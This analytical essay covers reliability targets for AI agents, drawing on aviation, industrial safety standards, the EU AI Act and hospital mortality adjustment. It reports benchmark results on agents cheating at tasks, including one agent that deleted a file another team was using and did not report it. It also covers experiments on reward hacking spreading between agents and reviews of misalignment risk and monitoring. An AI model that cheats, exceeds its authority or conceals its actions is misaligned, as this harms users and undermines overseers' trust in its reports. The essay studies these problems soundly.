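American and European certification rules sort failures of an airliner's systems by severity. A failure that would kill many people, usually by destroying the aircraft, may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The limit is about once in ten million hours for failures that could seriously injure or kill a few people, and once in 100,000 for less serious but still major ones.

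Regulators derived the strictest figure from the record of earlier aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft system failures caused roughly a tenth of these accidents, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that allowed rate equally among them.

These rates apply to a defined use. Manufacturers calculate them for a flight of average length in the conditions for which the aircraft is certified, and the flight manual limits the aircraft's weight, speed and kinds of operation. The rules can also become stricter as flights become more demanding. A twin-engine airliner normally has to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, in case an engine fails. To be approved for routes up to 120 minutes from an airport, an aircraft type must have no more than 0.05 engine shutdowns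 per 1,000 engine hours across the world's fleet. For 180 minutes, the limit is 60% lower, at 0.02.

None of these figures covers mistakes in software design. Regulators doubt that anyone can estimate such small probabilities for software, so they require more rigorous development and testing where a mistake could do more harm.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels. For equipment that works continuously or more than once a year, level 1 allows between one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours and one per million. Level 4 allows between one per 100 million hours and one per billion. Engineers assign a level to each safety function, such as stopping a saw blade within half a second when someone opens the guard. An engineer who moves the saw's sensor to a chemical reactor has to define a new function and work out which level it needs.

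Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to declare their accuracy in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum, but a buyer can use the declared figure as a target. The figure relates to the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines to include the context and conditions of use. If a provider has tested its software on applicants for warehouse jobs, a hospital can't rely on the declared accuracy when hiring surgeons.

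Users can migrate to harder tasks even within a defined use. Private pilots with glass cockpits could make longer trips in worse weather without exceeding what their aircraft were certified to do. But the developer of a general-purpose model defines its use far less narrowly. The same model may draft a birthday message and then move money between accounts, so a developer that promises one failure in 1,000 tasks hasn't specified which tasks that rate covers. The AI Act partly addresses this by treating a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose as the provider of a high-risk system. The company must then declare the system's accuracy for that use.

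### The same rate with 50 times the loss

Suppose an agent carries out a million tasks a day and fails on one in 1,000, at an average cost of $20 per failure. Two years later its failure rate is the same, but it carries out ten million tasks a day, and the average failure costs $100 because users have connected it to payment systems and customer accounts.

At the start: 1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × $20 = $20,000 a day

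Two years later: 10,000,000 × 1/1,000 × $100 = $1,000,000 a day

The agent has met the same target throughout, while the expected loss has grown 50-fold. To bring the daily loss back to $20,000, it would have to fail only once in 50,000 tasks. But much of the increase comes from volume. The expected loss per task has risen only fivefold, from 2 cents to 10 cents, and a failure rate of one in 5,000 would bring it back to 2 cents.

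People may not be worse off overall. If the average task was worth $1 at the start and $5 two years later, losses have stayed at 2% of the value. This scaling is why the sensible user accepted a constant error rate. However, some of the losses may fall on other people, as when a shop's agent charges a customer twice.

Even with constant volume, failures can become more severe while their rate stays the same, as in Anthropic's comparison with the mountaineering guide. Grading each failure by severity would reveal this. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a public collection of complaints about AI agents, grades 3,607 incidents this way. Its classifier rated about 41% negligible and 3.4% severe (critical or irreversible harm), and the collection tracks these shares by month. It is a useful model for grading failures, but it can't show how often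 severe ones happen, because nobody has verified the reports, people are more likely to post about dramatic failures, and it doesn't count the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

### Passing a test that never changes

A regulator could avoid the difficulty of measuring live use by setting a ceiling on failures in a fixed test. One test that could serve this purpose is part of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 set scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

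GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These gaps are good evidence that the models differ, because all three faced the same scenarios and Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. The test also allows comparisons over time. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%, so the fixed-task rate fell by 71%.

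The results are less useful for deciding whether a model meets a strict ceiling. Opus 5.5 would pass a 5% limit on its average score, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true failure rate could be above the limit. Rarer failures need far more testing. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure.

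Even a larger test would not show how often agents cheat in users' own work. If a company moved its agent from hour-long repairs to week-long projects, the agent might have many more chances to take a shortcut, but its score on the 25 scenarios would stay the same. The score also counts a deleted file and a harmless trick equally.

The rate can change even if the tasks don't become harder. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did if that cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a quarter of a company's agents had such a neighbour, 12.5% of its agents would cheat at these rates, and the company could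 easily miss this if it tested them one at a time.

Gray Swan could keep adding scenarios that resemble current use. It would then have to rerun older models on the new scenarios to preserve the comparison over time that makes a fixed test valuable.

### Meeting a rate by changing the tasks

A ceiling on the observed error rate reflects the tasks people choose to give a product, but a company can meet it without improving the product. Suppose an agent handles 900 easy tasks and 100 hard ones a day, and fails on 0.5% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones. It averages 14.5 failures a day, an error rate of 1.45%, which exceeds a ceiling of 1%.

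| Change | Tasks attempted | Failures | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 14.5 | 1.45% |
| Attract 1,000 more easy tasks | 2,000 | 19.5 | 0.98% |
| Refuse half the hard tasks | 950 | 9.5 | 1.00% |

Adding free reminders and recipe suggestions would be enough to bring the company's failure rate below the ceiling, even though the agent would fail more often each day. Refusing hard tasks does reduce the number of failures, and is sensible when a mistake would be dangerous. But users it refuses may turn to a less reliable tool, whose failures won't appear in the company's figures.

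A company could also report fewer failures by looking less carefully. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to find cheating in its tests, and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. If a company's monitor missed half the failures, a true rate of 2% would appear to meet the 1% ceiling. A target therefore needs an agreed detection method, which someone outside the company should check.

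### Adjusting for difficulty

In the example where losses grew 50-fold, the agent may have become much more reliable while its users switched to larger tasks. The figures below show one way its observed error rate could have stayed at 0.1%.

| Measure | At the start | Two years later | Ceiling at the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on small tasks | 0.05% | 0.02% | Met |
| Failures on large tasks | 0.55% | 0.12% | Met |
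| Share of tasks that are large | 10% | 80% | Exceeded |
| Observed error rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | Met |
| Error rate on the original task mix | 0.1% | 0.03% | Met |
| Expected loss per day | $20,000 | $1 million | Exceeded 50-fold |

Separate rates for small and large tasks show that the agent improved at both, which the overall rate hides. They also stop a company from using easy tasks to hide failures on hard ones. But each band of task lengths needs enough graded tasks to give a reliable rate, and tasks can still become harder within a band. For example, the top band might cover all tasks that would take a person more than four hours. Under the half-life model, an agent with a 20-hour horizon fails on about 16% of five-hour tasks. If its horizon grows to 100 hours and users move on to 50-hour tasks, it fails on 29% of them, so the band's failure rate nearly doubles even though the agent has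 improved at every length.

Hospitals face a similar problem because some treat sicker patients than others. In England, the NHS compares the number of deaths at each hospital with the number it would expect from the patients' ages, illnesses and other characteristics. Suppose 1% of routine patients and 10% of emergency patients die nationally. The expected number of deaths would be 55 at a hospital with 500 of each, and 19 at one with 900 routine and 100 emergency patients. If 44 patients die at the first hospital and 19 at the second, the first has more than twice as many deaths as the second, but 20% fewer than expected.

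AI companies could similarly report the error rate on a standard task mix. With the original mix in the example, the agent's later rate is 0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 0.12%, or 0.03%. This rate fairly reflects how much the agent improved and doesn't penalise the company for accepting harder work. But it fell by 70% while users' expected losses grew 50-fold, so it is a poor measure of the danger to them.

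The method also gives companies a reason to exaggerate difficulty. A company that labels medium tasks as hard would improve its adjusted rate, just as a hospital looks safer if it records more illnesses for each patient, because that raises its expected number of deaths. An independent body would need to define the labels and choose the mix of tasks, then update the mix occasionally while keeping results comparable with earlier years.

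### Limiting harm or use

Of the targets in the table, only a ceiling on expected harm directly limits the loss. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes a related approach to catastrophic risks from AI that acts against its developer's intentions. It includes claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and considers reversible and irreversible threats separately. These claims are judgments about danger, not failure rates per task.

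Expected harm is hard to estimate because rare disasters can account for most of it. Suppose one in a billion tasks causes $1 billion of damage. That adds $1 to the expected loss per task, ten times as much as all the ordinary failures in the example. At ten million tasks a day, such a disaster would happen once every 100 days on average, so a company would have about a 41% chance of seeing none in 90 days. If it saw none, its records would make the agent look far safer than it was.

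Tests before release have the same limitation. According to *The Perilous State of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI replayed about 1.3 million old conversations and could measure only behaviour that occurred at least once in about 200,000 messages. A failure that happened once in a million tasks would be too rare for that method to measure, but would occur ten times a day at the volume in the example.

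Someone also has to decide whose losses count and how to value harms such as a lost medical record. A limit on total harm would penalise a service for growing, even if the service replaced people who made more mistakes. A company might also avoid the limit by splitting the service in two. A limit per task avoids both problems but lets total harm grow with the number of tasks.

Restricting what people may do with a model avoids the need for some of these estimates. For example, Anthropic's terms limit Claude Mythos Preview to cybersecurity, which provides part of the definition of use that a general-purpose model lacks. But users lose the value of everything else the model could have done safely.

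Contract terms also depend on people obeying them, whereas a payment system that blocks transfers above $50 works even if an employee tells the agent to send more. Technical limits like this suit an agent with a few known tools. They are harder to design for a programming agent that can write new tools for itself, and a developer can't enforce them on models that anyone can download and modify.

### Reviewing a system when its use changes

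A company could instead keep its target and agree to review it when use changes. The growth in the share of large tasks from 10% to 80% in the example would be an obvious reason for a review. Other reasons include giving an agent access to a new kind of account or letting it act without approval.

The trigger needs a sensible baseline. Suppose a company holds a review only if the share of large tasks doubles within a quarter. If the share grew by half every quarter, it would rise from 10% to 76% in five quarters without triggering a review. If the company instead compared the share with its level at the last review, when it was 10%, it would hold another review after two quarters. The company would also need to monitor what users do, which costs money and can intrude on their privacy.

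Anthropic already has a trigger based on capability. If it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes that report's analysis. For Claude Mythos Preview, it carried out a 24-hour alignment review before letting employees use an early version widely. But a trigger based on new models could miss changes in how people use existing ones.

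A risk can be low mainly because a model's capabilities are limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

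This kind of risk may not stay low as models improve. Anthropic warns in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that its current methods could easily be inadequate for significantly more advanced systems. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so their conclusions are an informed judgment rather than a measurement of the risk.

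People can also disagree about whether a system has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the same document, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. A trigger that relies on such a test could stop working just as models become capable enough to need a review.

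### Why keep a fixed rate?

Each alternative gives a company more to argue about. In the example, the agent's later error rate is 0.03% on the original task mix and 0.1% on the new one, so a company that could choose the mix would pick the original. It could also argue over which tasks are large, how much a lost record is worth or whether a change in use is big enough to justify a review. With a simple ceiling of one failure in 1,000 tasks, two failures in 1,000 is a breach, and the company can't excuse it by pointing out that its users have become more ambitious.

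A simple rate lets customers compare products and regulators notice when one gets worse. Aviation's limit of one failure per billion flight hours depends on an arbitrary guess that an airliner has 100 possible catastrophic failures, but it gives every manufacturer the same standard to meet. A customer or regulator could therefore keep a ceiling on the observed rate and also require separate figures for hard and severe cases. These requirements may be the most anyone can specify for a chat assistant with millions of different uses.

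For an agent with a narrow job, a company can include the permitted use in the safety target. For instance, it might require that the agent send no more than one in 100,000 refunds to the wrong person, and only let it handle refunds of up to $50. If the company later raised the limit to $5,000, it would have to reconsider the target. To keep the maximum expected loss per refund the same, it would have to allow no more than one such mistake in ten million refunds.
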